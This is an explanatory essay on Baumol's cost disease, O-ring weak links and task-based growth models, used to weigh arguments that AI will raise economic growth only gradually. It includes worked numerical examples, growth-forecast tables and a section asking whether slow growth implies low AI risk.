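# Baumol's cost disease and bottlenecks as reasons to expect gradual change from AI

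## What is Baumol's cost disease, and what is a bottleneck?

Baumol's cost disease, or the Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative cost of goods and services whose production hardly becomes more efficient while other production does. Live music and classroom teaching are the usual examples. The Princeton economists William Baumol and William Bowen developed the idea in the mid-1960s to explain why theatres and orchestras kept running short of money. Economists now apply it to artificial intelligence, usually alongside the broader idea of a bottleneck, which is a necessary input or task that limits total output because it is hard to increase. If AI makes some kinds of work nearly free but leaves others as slow as before, the slow work may limit how fast the whole economy grows, which is why many economists expect gradual change from AI.

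### The string quartet

Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, traced the financial problems of the arts to the technology of live performance. Output per hour in the American economy had risen by roughly 2% a year for half a century, but performers could not match that because audiences pay for the performers' labour itself. In a passage reprinted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they observe that a 45-minute Schubert quartet still takes its four players about three hours of labour in total. Baumol gave another example in an interview, Eastman School of Music's *Symphony Orchestra Economics*. A half-hour Haydn symphony for 30 musicians takes 15 hours of labour, as it did at the end of the eighteenth century, while the labour needed to make a car falls by more than 3% a year.

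Musicians' pay cannot stay flat for long while other wages rise, because musicians can do other work. Peter Albin, an economist who reviewed *Performing Arts*, argued that as wages rise elsewhere, people will turn away from careers in music unless performers' pay keeps up to some extent. The orchestra therefore has to pay more because car workers produce more. At the car plant, the extra output per hour offsets the higher wage, so the cost of a car need not rise. The orchestra has no extra output to offset the higher wage, so the cost of a concert rises by the full amount.

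*Baumol Effect Is A Blessing, Not A Disease*, from Inside the Arts, quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok's figures for a Beethoven quartet that takes 2.66 hours of labour. At the average wage of $1.14 an hour in 1826, that labour was worth $3.02. At the later wage of $26.44, it is worth about $70. The playing is the same, but it has become more expensive because an hour of anybody's time could now produce far more of other things, which are given up when the quartet is played. Technology investors now commonly use the same logic. Danco (2025), in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, notes that an American with a hole in the wall would probably pay less for a flatscreen television to cover it than for a handyman to mend it.

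### Baumol's model and a worked example

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the story into a small model. The economy has a progressive sector, where output per hour grows at a steady rate, and a stagnant sector, where it does not grow. Labour is the only cost, and wages are the same in both sectors because workers can move between them. The cost of a unit of the stagnant good therefore rises without limit relative to the cost of the other good.

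The effect on the economy depends on how buyers respond to the rising price. If they buy less of the stagnant good, so that they keep spending the same fraction of their income on each good, its output shrinks towards zero relative to the other's. Baumol thought this had already happened to hand-worked furniture and great country houses. But people keep buying some things whatever they cost, or buy more of them as they grow richer, and he put higher education in this group. If the two outputs stay in proportion, workers must keep moving into the stagnant sector, and the growth rate of the whole economy sinks towards zero.

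Suppose an economy has 100 workers who produce two goods, concerts and radios, and consume them in equal amounts. At first, each worker can make one unit of either good a year, so 50 workers make concerts and 50 make radios. Productivity then grows continuously at 4% a year in radios and stays the same in concerts. After 50 years, a radio worker makes about 7.4 radios a year. To keep the quantities equal, 88 workers now have to give concerts, and the other 12 make 88 radios.

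| Year | Workers giving concerts | Units of each good | Price of a concert, in radios | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 73 | 73 | 2.7 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 88 | 88 | 7.4 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 98 | 98 | 54.6 | 0.1% |

Baumol's formula for the growth rate is r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where r is productivity growth in the progressive sector, t is time in years, and K is the initial ratio of concert workers to radio workers, here 1. Growth starts at 2% because only half the workforce is in the sector that improves, and it falls as that share shrinks. Radio productivity still rises 4% a year in the last row of the table, as in the first, but by then very few people make radios.

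The word "disease" is misleading, because people in this example end up better off. After 50 years they have 88 of each good instead of 50, so living standards are about three quarters higher, and nobody ever had to give up a concert to get a radio. Concerts are expensive in year 50 only because radios are cheap. But consumption can never quite double, however good radio-making becomes, because all 100 workers together could give only 100 concerts.

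The ceiling comes from the assumption that people insist on equal amounts of both goods. If they had instead kept spending half their income on each, the workforce would have stayed split 50–50 forever. Concerts would have stayed at 50, radios would have risen to about 370 in year 50, and growth, with each good weighted by its share of spending, would have held at 2% a year. Productivity is the same in both cases, which differ only in how willing people are to take more radios in place of concerts. Much of the dispute about AI and growth is over how readily people would make such substitutions in the real economy.

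### The economic vocabulary

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage increase after adjusting for inflation. GDP per person is the usual rough measure of living standards. Timothy Taylor notes in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that American income per person has grown about 2% a year on average since 1870.

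Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that isn't explained by more labour or more capital (machines, buildings and software). If a farm with the same workers, land and tractors harvests 2% more because it plants better seed, its TFP has risen by 2%. In the example of concerts and radios, all the growth is TFP growth because the workforce is constant and there is no capital.

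The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one thing can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers or firms change the ratio of two quantities when the relative price changes by 1%. People who insist on equal numbers of concerts and radios have an elasticity of zero. People who always spend the same share of their budget on each have an elasticity of one. Between zero and one, a good that becomes relatively more expensive takes a growing share of spending, even though people buy relatively less of it. Above one, people switch so readily that the good's share of spending shrinks toward zero as its relative price keeps rising.

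Economists studying automation apply the same measure to tasks. In a task-based growth model, output is made from many tasks, each done by people or by machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the example of threshing. Farm workers once did it by hand, and a single combine harvester now does the work of dozens. In their model, a firm hands a task to machines when machines become cheaper, and economic growth comes largely from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. People and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for each other, since no amount of threshing makes up for an unplanted field. Jones and Tonetti therefore set σ below one, which means total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. They call the scarce, bottleneck tasks "weak links".

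Explosive growth means growth about ten times faster than the historical rate. Forecasters usually put the threshold at 30% a year for the world economy, at which output doubles in less than three years. Some economists use the term more strictly, for a mathematical case in which growth accelerates until income becomes infinite on a specific date.

### The O-ring

The idea of a weak link owes a good deal to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Investigators traced the failure to the O-rings, rubber seals between sections of a booster rocket, which had stiffened in unusually cold weather. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the failure of one kind was enough to destroy it. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses the shuttle as the model for a class of production processes.

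Kremer's formula makes expected output proportional to all the workers' skill levels multiplied together. Each skill level is between 0 and 1 and represents the average fraction of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. If ten workers each have a skill of 0.95, the product keeps about 60% of its value, and if each has 0.99 it keeps about 90%. Raising each worker's skill by 0.04 thus raises output by about half, which helped Kremer explain how modest differences in skill between countries might go with enormous differences in income. Because no skill level can exceed 1, the fraction of value that survives can never exceed the lowest skill level, so nine workers with a skill of 1 and one with a skill of 0.5 would produce half the full value.

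Kremer assumes that a firm cannot make up for low skill by hiring more people, so two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks cannot replace one good one. He also predicts that skilled workers will end up together, because a firm whose other staff rarely make mistakes has the most to lose from one careless colleague and so bids the most for careful people. That would explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

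Kremer was writing about poor countries and wages, not automation, and the tasks in his model vary in quality. Growth economists have since applied his idea to the quantity of each task, as Jones and Tonetti do when they credit him for the notion of weak links. This step is reasonable, but it is an extra assumption, because the fact that a bad seal can destroy a rocket doesn't show that an economy with abundant software and scarce nurses behaves the same way.

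### Three claims that go by the same name

Discussions of AI and growth often merge three claims that a person could accept or reject separately: that stagnant sectors take a growing share of the economy, that every essential task limits output, and that physical inputs limit output.

Baumol's claim about growing shares concerns prices and spending. Economists mostly accept that the mechanism exists, though Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease*, a report on a panel of leading economists, records disagreement over which industries it affects. No one on the panel expected string quartets to become more productive, but several thought health care and education had more room to improve than people commonly suppose.

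Baumol's model assumes that certain activities are stagnant and derives the consequences. It does not cover what machines can learn to do. Baumol believed that an activity's technological structure determines whether it is stagnant or progressive, and he doubted that teaching machines or closed-circuit television would ever let a teacher handle far larger classes. But that was a judgement about the technology of 1967, separate from the algebra. If an AI system could teach as well as a person, teaching would become a progressive activity, and the same equations would predict falling costs. Cost disease therefore cannot by itself show that AI will leave any particular sector stagnant. Anyone who cites it against rapid growth, as the economist Tyler Cowen does, also needs a reason to think that AI will fail to improve the large stagnant sectors.

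The claim about essential tasks concerns production, and it can hold even when those tasks take up little spending. The space shuttle's O-rings, for example, were essential but a trivial part of its cost. A sector can also grow expensive without limiting the rest of the economy. If audiences tire of paying for live quartets, the quartets disappear and other production continues. Both claims hold when σ is below one, because the scarce tasks then limit output and absorb a growing share of spending. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) base their account of AI on this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In such models the limit has a definite size, which depends on σ and on the share of the economy's work that is not automated. It lasts only as long as people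 still do some essential task.

A bottleneck can also be a physical input, such as land, energy, ore or laboratory time, rather than human labour. Taylor notes in Conversable Economist that AI will not create more land or natural resources, so energy and physical goods will remain scarce even if screen entertainment becomes limitless. This limit would remain under full automation, where machines can do every task that production requires, including the physical ones, because a factory with no human workers would still need copper and electricity.

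## Who argues from bottlenecks to a gradual AI transformation, and what do they claim?

The best-known case for gradual change on these grounds comes from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) makes the case in nine short points, which begin with cost disease and go on to regulators, human colleagues, economic history and market prices.

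### Why very capable AI might add only half a point of growth

Cowen writes that much of the American economy consists of governmental or government-subsidised sectors that are inefficient and slow to respond, and that such sectors tend to grow as a share of the total. He expects them to adopt AI slowly and use it poorly, and he suggests that doubters sit in on a university faculty senate meeting. He expects these sectors to stay stagnant because of how institutions behave, regardless of what AI can do.

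In January 2026, Tyler Cowen said that government, non-profits, higher education and large parts of health care make up about half of GDP, according to the interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026). If AI adds nothing in that half, the other half has to grow one percentage point faster for the whole economy to grow half a point faster. The faster-growing half may also shrink as a share of spending, as in Baumol's model, so each further gain there would add less to overall growth.

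Cowen's example of a bottleneck is drug approval. If AI multiplied the rate of good drug ideas by ten, the US Food and Drug Administration would still approve medicines at its old pace, which would limit the number of new drugs. Slow adopters, staff who hate AI and energy shortages can hold back output in the same way. He told The Economist in 2025 that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*).

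The drug example is weaker than it seems because most candidate drugs fail in trials. If AI chose candidates that failed less often, the same number of trials would yield more medicines. Even when a bottleneck limits how many things get through, better AI can raise the value of each one.

Cowen then applies Kremer's O-ring idea to teams of people and machines. In some settings the worst performer determines the result for everyone, as when a basketball team's opponents keep shooting over its weakest defender. Cowen expects humans to soon be the weakest members of the team in the areas where AI does best, and he expects AI to improve them only slowly. Much of the benefit of a smarter model would then be lost, because the people working with it could hardly tell the difference. He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that extra intelligence doesn't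 raise output dramatically. He makes an exception for specialised calculations that the machine can do without working with people.

In Kremer's model, firms with careful workers avoid hiring careless ones, and a firm whose AI systems outperform its people has the same motive to remove people from the process. So Cowen's O-ring point holds only while someone has to stay on the team, whether because the law requires it, machines still can't do the job, or customers want a person there.

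Cowen also argues from history. New technologies usually spread more slowly than well-informed observers expect, and electricity arguably took up to forty years, though he thinks AI will spread faster than that. Life in North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, yet annual growth has rarely strayed far from 2%. He says he can't explain this steadiness, but he takes it as a reason to distrust confident forecasts far from 2%. He also doubts that growth theory can settle the matter, because AI is partly more labour, partly more capital and partly higher TFP. He compares it to a piece of Star Trek technology that has landed in the backyard. His doubt about theory also applies to the formal models on his own side of the question, such as Jones and Tonetti's account of weak links. Finally, he points out that market prices don't reflect an expectation of very rapid transformation,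 although traders know all about AI.

From this, Cowen estimates that AI will raise growth by about half a percentage point a year, which he calls "very much a guess". An economy growing at 2.5% a year instead of 2% would be about 16% larger after 30 years. He expects compounding to make the world very different within a few decades, though people who don't follow such things closely may notice little from one year to the next.

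Cowen says that none of this comes from pessimism about AI models, and that he is about as optimistic about the technology as the average person working on it. Many economists hold a similar combination of views. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) includes a summary of a large survey in which economists and AI experts expected major progress in AI but growth rates much like today's. When the researchers told them to assume extremely rapid progress by 2030, they forecast annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. Disagreement about what AI will be able to do accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts. The forecasters therefore differ mainly over how the economy will respond, which is also the question Cowen focuses on.

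Cowen has kept to his estimate in 2026. In the January interview he again said half a point and allowed that a full point was possible. He gave a keynote at an AI conference in New York on 21 May 2026. As New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes it, "human bottlenecks" limit the effect to a rise in growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. His estimate can stay the same as models improve because he argues that people and institutions set the pace. So advances in AI's abilities can't count against the estimate unless they lead to faster adoption or faster measured growth.

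### What double-digit growth would require

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reach a higher number in a different way. They start with the forecasts they reject. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness*, wrote of 30% or more, and a researcher at Anthropic has advised people to plan for the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

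Moll and Imas concede a good deal to these forecasters. They think that the explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue. They also accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. A textbook model will produce an explosion once capital replaces labour, because automation removes labour as the bottleneck and extra machines no longer run into a shortage of workers. But that result depends on assumptions, and Moll and Imas think that all five of these have to hold in the real economy:

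1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No cyber incidents caused by AI destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The assumption about spending is Baumol's point in another form. It fails if people want things whose production still needs human workers or scarce materials. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and relational goods, which buyers value partly because a person provides them. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes experiments by Imas and other researchers in which buyers paid a premium for owning something that others couldn't have, and the premium fell by half when a machine had made it. If that holds outside the laboratory,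 cheap manufactured goods will push spending towards teaching, care, hospitality and live performance, where productivity rises slowly.

Economists have paid less attention to who will buy the extra output. Leam (2026) objects in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* that almost all economic studies of AI focus on how much more productive it could make people, while few examine what the extra productivity is for. Leam compares Anthropic's three scenarios, in which annual growth is 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%, to the spread of broadband, which added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. Moll and Imas point out that only the extreme scenario reaches double digits.

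The conclusion is more likely than its five required conditions make it seem, because the conditions are not independent. If AI did automate research, the results would probably include better robots and cheaper energy, which would speed up automation elsewhere and ease the shortage of physical inputs. On the other hand, for the bottleneck argument to work, each obstacle only has to last for the 10 to 15 years that Moll and Imas are discussing, and they leave open what happens by 2080 or 2100.

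They also advise readers to think in levels before growth rates. Someone who wants to predict growth should first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the annual rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows at 16.6%. Applied to the forecasts above, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Growth a year | Whose figure | Size after 15 years (today = 1) | Size after 30 years |
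|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Long-run American trend | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2.5% | Cowen | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas | 1.8–2.1 | 3.2–4.3 |
| 10–15% | Amodei | 4.2–8.1 | 17–66 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 51 | About 2,600 |

The exercise shows how extreme the high forecasts are. It still relies on intuition, though, since a person's sense of how rich people could plausibly be in 15 years comes from a lifetime of growth at about 2%. The table also shows that "gradual" covers a wide range of growth rates. Moll and Imas stress that their 4–5% is a reasonable baseline rather than a forecast, and they describe it as already massive. It would roughly double the economy in 15 years, while Cowen's figure would raise it by less than half.

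### A bet at four to one

Moll and Andrew Ho have bet $240,000 against fast growth, and Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and William MacAskill, a philosopher known for his work on humanity's long-term future, have bet $60,000 on it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. Only human beings count as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

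At those odds the fast-growth side should expect to profit if the chance of such a year is above 20%, and Moll's side if it is below. The two sides might therefore disagree less than the headline suggests, since someone who put the chance at 15% and someone who put it at 25% would take opposite sides of the bet. The threshold is also far above normal growth. Moll would win even if the American economy grew 8% a year until 2033, which would transform living standards. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

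### Regulated sectors and unwritten knowledge

By 2023 other writers had made parts of this case sector by sector. The economist Eli Dourado focused on housing, energy, transport and health care, where computers, the internet and smartphones had not removed the largest obstacles. Developers need permission to build housing. Clinical trials now cost up to $500,000 per patient by one estimate he cites, and he blames most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry. He thought AI would transform media, but media make up perhaps 2% of world output. He concluded that productivity would keep stagnating, however good the models became, unless governments did the slow political work of reform.

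In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, journalist Arjun Ramani and AI researcher Zhengdong Wang write that Dourado's four sectors make up more than a third of American GDP. They illustrate Baumol's effect with an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but leaves construction unchanged, the economy may only double in size, for the same reason that cheap radios could never quite double consumption when people also wanted concerts. The same limit applies to research. An AI system might summarise every existing scientific paper, but if the next paper needs someone to pipette fluids into test tubes, it can't be finished faster than that person works.

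Ramani and Wang add that much of what skilled people know has never been written down, an obstacle that Dourado's sectors don't capture. A detailed recipe doesn't make a novice a good cook, and they doubt that a system trained on text can easily pick up what chefs or managers learn by doing. They also note that societies often decline to use technology they already have. London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median, although machines that could partly or wholly replace them have existed for decades.

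Their essay also lists technical hurdles, including the difficulty of robotics, a possible shortage of training data and the cost of larger models. Much of that list reflects the state of AI in 2023. Moll and Imas, writing three years later, accept the claims about AI's capabilities and base their case on economics, which makes it harder to answer.

### What these writers conclude about catastrophe

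In his February 2025 post, Cowen draws no conclusions about catastrophic risk. He has discussed that risk elsewhere, but on other grounds. In an interview with the magazine The Point before the release of GPT-4, excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had never found it convincing that AI would rise up and destroy the world, because it didn't think and couldn't act on the physical world in the necessary way. Those reasons fitted the chatbots of the time, but they fit AI agents that operate computers by themselves much less well.

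A few weeks later, in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) recommended "radical agnosticism" about the long run. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, so he treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it, but he wants development to go ahead. The essay starts from the premise that AI will end a long period without radical technological change and cause great upheaval, so his calm about extinction does not rest on his modest growth estimate.

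One problem with the agnostic argument is that many individually unlikely disasters can add up to a substantial chance that one happens. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, objected that uncertainty is not evidence of safety, and estimated the existential risk from AI at 33%. In the 2023 EconTalk podcast episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowen argued that the worriers needed to make a more convincing case and were too ready to empower the state. He did not give slow growth as a reason there either.

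Moll and Imas's list includes the assumption that no AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value, so harm from AI is one of their reasons for expecting slower growth. If they are right, disappointing growth could be a symptom of danger and isn't necessarily reassuring. Dourado draws no conclusions about safety from his conclusion about productivity. Ramani and Wang open by mentioning risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war among the things people expect from an unprecedented technology. They then set out to "temper your expectations", but the argument that follows is about economic growth. A reader could easily come away thinking that it had also tempered expectations about those risks.

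Someone can believe in bottlenecks without believing that AI is safe. Jones (2026), a prominent economist of bottlenecks, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. The economist Arnold Kling shared Jones's summary in his newsletter and called it a "fairly standard economist's take".

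### How a claim about growth becomes a claim about safety

The step from claims about growth to claims about safety is usually made in commentary, often by appeal to market prices. The Japan Times opinion column *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) contrasts one OpenAI co-founder's forecast of radical abundance with another's warning of existential risk, then proposes checking such predictions against what investors are willing to pay. It treats prosperity and extinction as two outcomes of a single event, the arrival of transformative AI, and market prices as already reflecting investors' views of that event.

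According to Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI to make forecasts that an investor could act on. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replies that they already do, and that their advice is mostly to buy. They believe that AI will be transformative and that it may cause extinction, and the first belief matters more to an investor. He therefore sees the financial opposite of their position as the view that AI is a bubble, and he concedes that it is a little embarrassing for people worried about AI to sound so much like the optimists. Market prices that implied no transformation would count against both groups. But prices are evidence about the danger only insofar as they are evidence about the transformation, since no investment pays out to anyone after human extinction.

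Will Rinehart makes the argument more directly in a policy piece, *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (2024), which responds to a journalist who wanted more economists in discussions of superintelligence. He cites the Baumol effect and the slow spread of earlier inventions, such as telephone switchboards, which took nearly a century to become fully automatic. He argues that explosive growth would require data centres without permit delays and businesses that change their methods at once. He expects a future in which AI changes everything "and we still muddle through". His evidence is about jobs and the pace of adoption, so it gives much more support to the prediction that workers and firms will have time to adjust than to the idea that people will keep control of systems more capable than themselves.

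Other newsletters don't take that step. *The pause before the gale*, in Faster, Please!, argues that corporate customers are slow to switch in order to reassure investors who feared that Anthropic's new tools would ruin established software companies. That inference is sound as far as it goes, because the harm to those companies depends on how fast their customers switch.

Written out in full, the inference from bottlenecks to safety has four steps:

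1. Bottlenecks bind. AI makes some work much faster, but slow institutions, human colleagues and physical inputs hold back total output.
2. So growth is slow. For Cowen this means about 2.5% a year, and for Moll and Imas 4–5% is a reasonable baseline.
3. So change is slow. This step treats GDP as a measure of how much AI alters the world, yet Moll and Imas warn that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits, and the description of Cowen's 2026 keynote promises radical change in jobs and status at 2.5% growth.
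4. So the risk is low. A slowly changing world would have time to notice dangers and correct them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this step, while Jones accepts that bottlenecks slow growth and thinks they may make AI more dangerous.

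## How can a few unautomated tasks cap growth?

The argument that bottlenecks provide safety starts from the claim that machines can become extremely good at most work without making the economy extremely rich. Growth theorists have a short argument for that claim, which requires little more than school algebra. Much of the later work builds on a model by Aghion and colleagues.

### A ceiling on output

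In their task-based model, one worker produces one unit of a task that only people can do, one machine produces one unit of an automated task, and the economy spreads its workers and its machines evenly over their respective tasks. Output is then

Y = A × [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and β is the share of tasks that machines do. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. As the number of machines grows, the first term in the brackets therefore approaches zero, and output approaches a ceiling that depends on the number of workers but not on the number of machines.

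Suppose there are 100 workers, machines do half the tasks, σ is 0.5 and A is 1. Output is 200 with 100 machines, 364 with 1,000 and 396 with 10,000. Adding more machines brings output closer to 400, but it never reaches it.

In an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which Aghion, Jones and Jones take as their starting point, σ equals 1. The same three quantities of machines would then give outputs of 200, 632 and 2,000, with no ceiling. But in his model, automation raises both the growth rate and machine owners' share of income. In the United States, both stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, while machines kept taking over work. Setting σ below 1 is one way to reconcile automation with that record.

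### Why machines can do nearly everything and earn a third of the income

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest. In this model, the capital share can be far below 99% even if machines do 99% of all tasks, because the income from machines depends on the price of what they make, which falls as their output becomes abundant.

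Suppose machines do 90% of tasks and produce 18 times as much of each one as people produce of theirs. If σ is 0.5, a unit of automated output sells for 1/324 of the price of a unit of human output, so buyers spend 1/18 as much on each automated task as on each human one. There are nine times as many automated tasks, so total spending on them is half of what goes to human work, and the capital share is one third.

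More automation raises that figure, and more plentiful machine output lowers it. If machines took over 99% of tasks and the ratio stayed at 18 to 1, the capital share would rise to about 85%. If automation stopped at 90% and machine output became another ten times more plentiful, the share would fall to about 5%. Aghion and colleagues describe the outcome as a race. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet the capital share levels off at around a third, leaving workers about two thirds of all income. Farming and manufacturing shrink as a share of GDP along the way because their prices fall so fast.

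That result is possible but fairly fragile. It requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, and if machines take over tasks too quickly relative to investment, the capital share can still climb to 100%. The three economists concede that nobody knows enough about how automation comes about to say which force should be stronger.

Still, the example shows why the division of income can be a poor measure of how far automation has progressed. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose from 35% to 42%.

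### What infinitely good AI would be worth

Jones and Tonetti use a model of the same family to put a number on the ceiling. They suppose that AI makes certain tasks infinitely productive while everything else stays as it was, and ask how much output would rise. The answer depends only on σ and on s, the share of total costs that those tasks account for today. It takes four steps to derive:

1. Write p for (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1. In the model, output raised to the power −p equals a sum with one term for each task. A task's term shrinks as the economy produces more of that task, and a smaller sum means a larger output.
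2. In competitive markets, each task's share of the sum equals its share of total costs. The tasks that AI takes over therefore make up a fraction s of the sum.
3. Infinite productivity shrinks their terms to zero, so the sum falls to 1 − s of its former size.
4. To turn the sum back into output, raise it to the power −1/p. Output rises by the factor (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the arithmetic is the same as for a commute. If a driver spends a third of the trip at red lights, removing all the lights cuts the trip to two thirds of its original time, so the driver could make 1.5 times as many trips in a day. No further change at the junctions can shorten the trip, because the rest of it is driving.

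The table shows how many times larger output would become.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | Share of costs, s | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| All but one part in a hundred | 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that infinite software would make people just 2% richer. That ceiling covers only the tasks that software performs now. If excellent software were free, firms would presumably use it for work that people currently do, which would make s larger. The formula leaves this out because it holds the set of tasks that benefit fixed.

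The row for cognitive work covers anything that a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. At σ = 0.3, making cognitive work free and unlimited raises output by only 19%, or about nine years of ordinary American growth. At σ = 0.75, it more than triples output.

Changing σ moved the headline figure within a few months. In their January conference slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.5, which put the gain from cognitive work at 50%. If that gain arrived within a decade, they observed, it could add about five percentage points a year to growth, but the gain would be one-time. In the March version of the paper they lowered σ to 0.3, and most of the gain disappeared. A later essay by Jones, as Conversable Economist reports it,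 again gives 19% for replacing all cognitive labour, but it assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2, whereas output would double if σ were 0.5.

The results in the table are just as sensitive to the share of costs left unautomated. Each halving of that share multiplies output by 1.35 if σ is 0.3, by 2 if it is 0.5, and by 8 if it is 0.75. Going from 95% to 99% automated removes only four more percentage points of costs, but it doubles output even at σ = 0.3. Most of the gain therefore comes at the end, and Jones concludes that growth won't accelerate much until the vast majority of weak links are gone. He gives the example of a chain of 20 links, where making 17 infinitely strong may have only modest effects. If the links cost the same, the formula gives a gain of 2.3 times for σ = 0.3 and 6.7 times for σ = 0.5. These gains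 are modest only compared with an infinite one, since even the smaller equals about 40 years of growth at 2%.

The result also depends on whether 95% refers to costs or to tasks. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to an economy that automates 95% of tasks, which is the same as 95% of costs if all tasks cost the same. But they estimate that the 19% of tasks people still did in 2023 accounted for 58% of costs. If those tasks cost about the same as each other, the last 5% of tasks would account for roughly 15% of costs today. Making everything else infinitely productive would then multiply output by 6.6 at σ = 0.5, instead of by 20.

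When σ is low, a large but finite productivity gain raises output almost as much as an infinite one. If AI made cognitive work ten times as productive, output would rise by 43% at σ = 0.5, compared with 50% for infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3 the two increases would be almost identical. With σ this low, output would be nearly the same whether AI systems were ten times or a million times as productive as people, so GDP would be a poor gauge of their capabilities. The gap is larger at σ = 0.75, because a tenfold improvement would multiply output by only 1.8, compared with 3.4 for infinite productivity.

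### Work that always needs people

Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which 5% of tasks are never automated. Their examples of work that may resist automation for at least several decades include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom.

While machines are improving at the other 95%, output grows quickly, because each improvement relieves a shortage. Once no shortages are left to relieve, output depends entirely on how much people produce in the remaining tasks. Output can then grow only as fast as the workforce grows and people get better at those tasks, and income per person can grow only as fast as people get better at them.

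Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at a given task by 0.5% a year. They chose this figure by judgement, guided by estimates suggesting that such improvement is very slow. They think a college graduate today would probably be only slightly better than a graduate of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer. Incomes growing at 0.5% a year take about 139 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2%.

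In this final stage of Baumol's cost disease, nearly all income goes to labour because everything else is almost free. Nearly all workers have jobs like nursing, electrical work or kindergarten teaching, and they are very well off. By the formula, if the tasks that are never automated account for 5% of costs today, incomes end up 3.6 times higher with σ at 0.3 and 20 times higher with σ at 0.5, not counting any improvement in those tasks.

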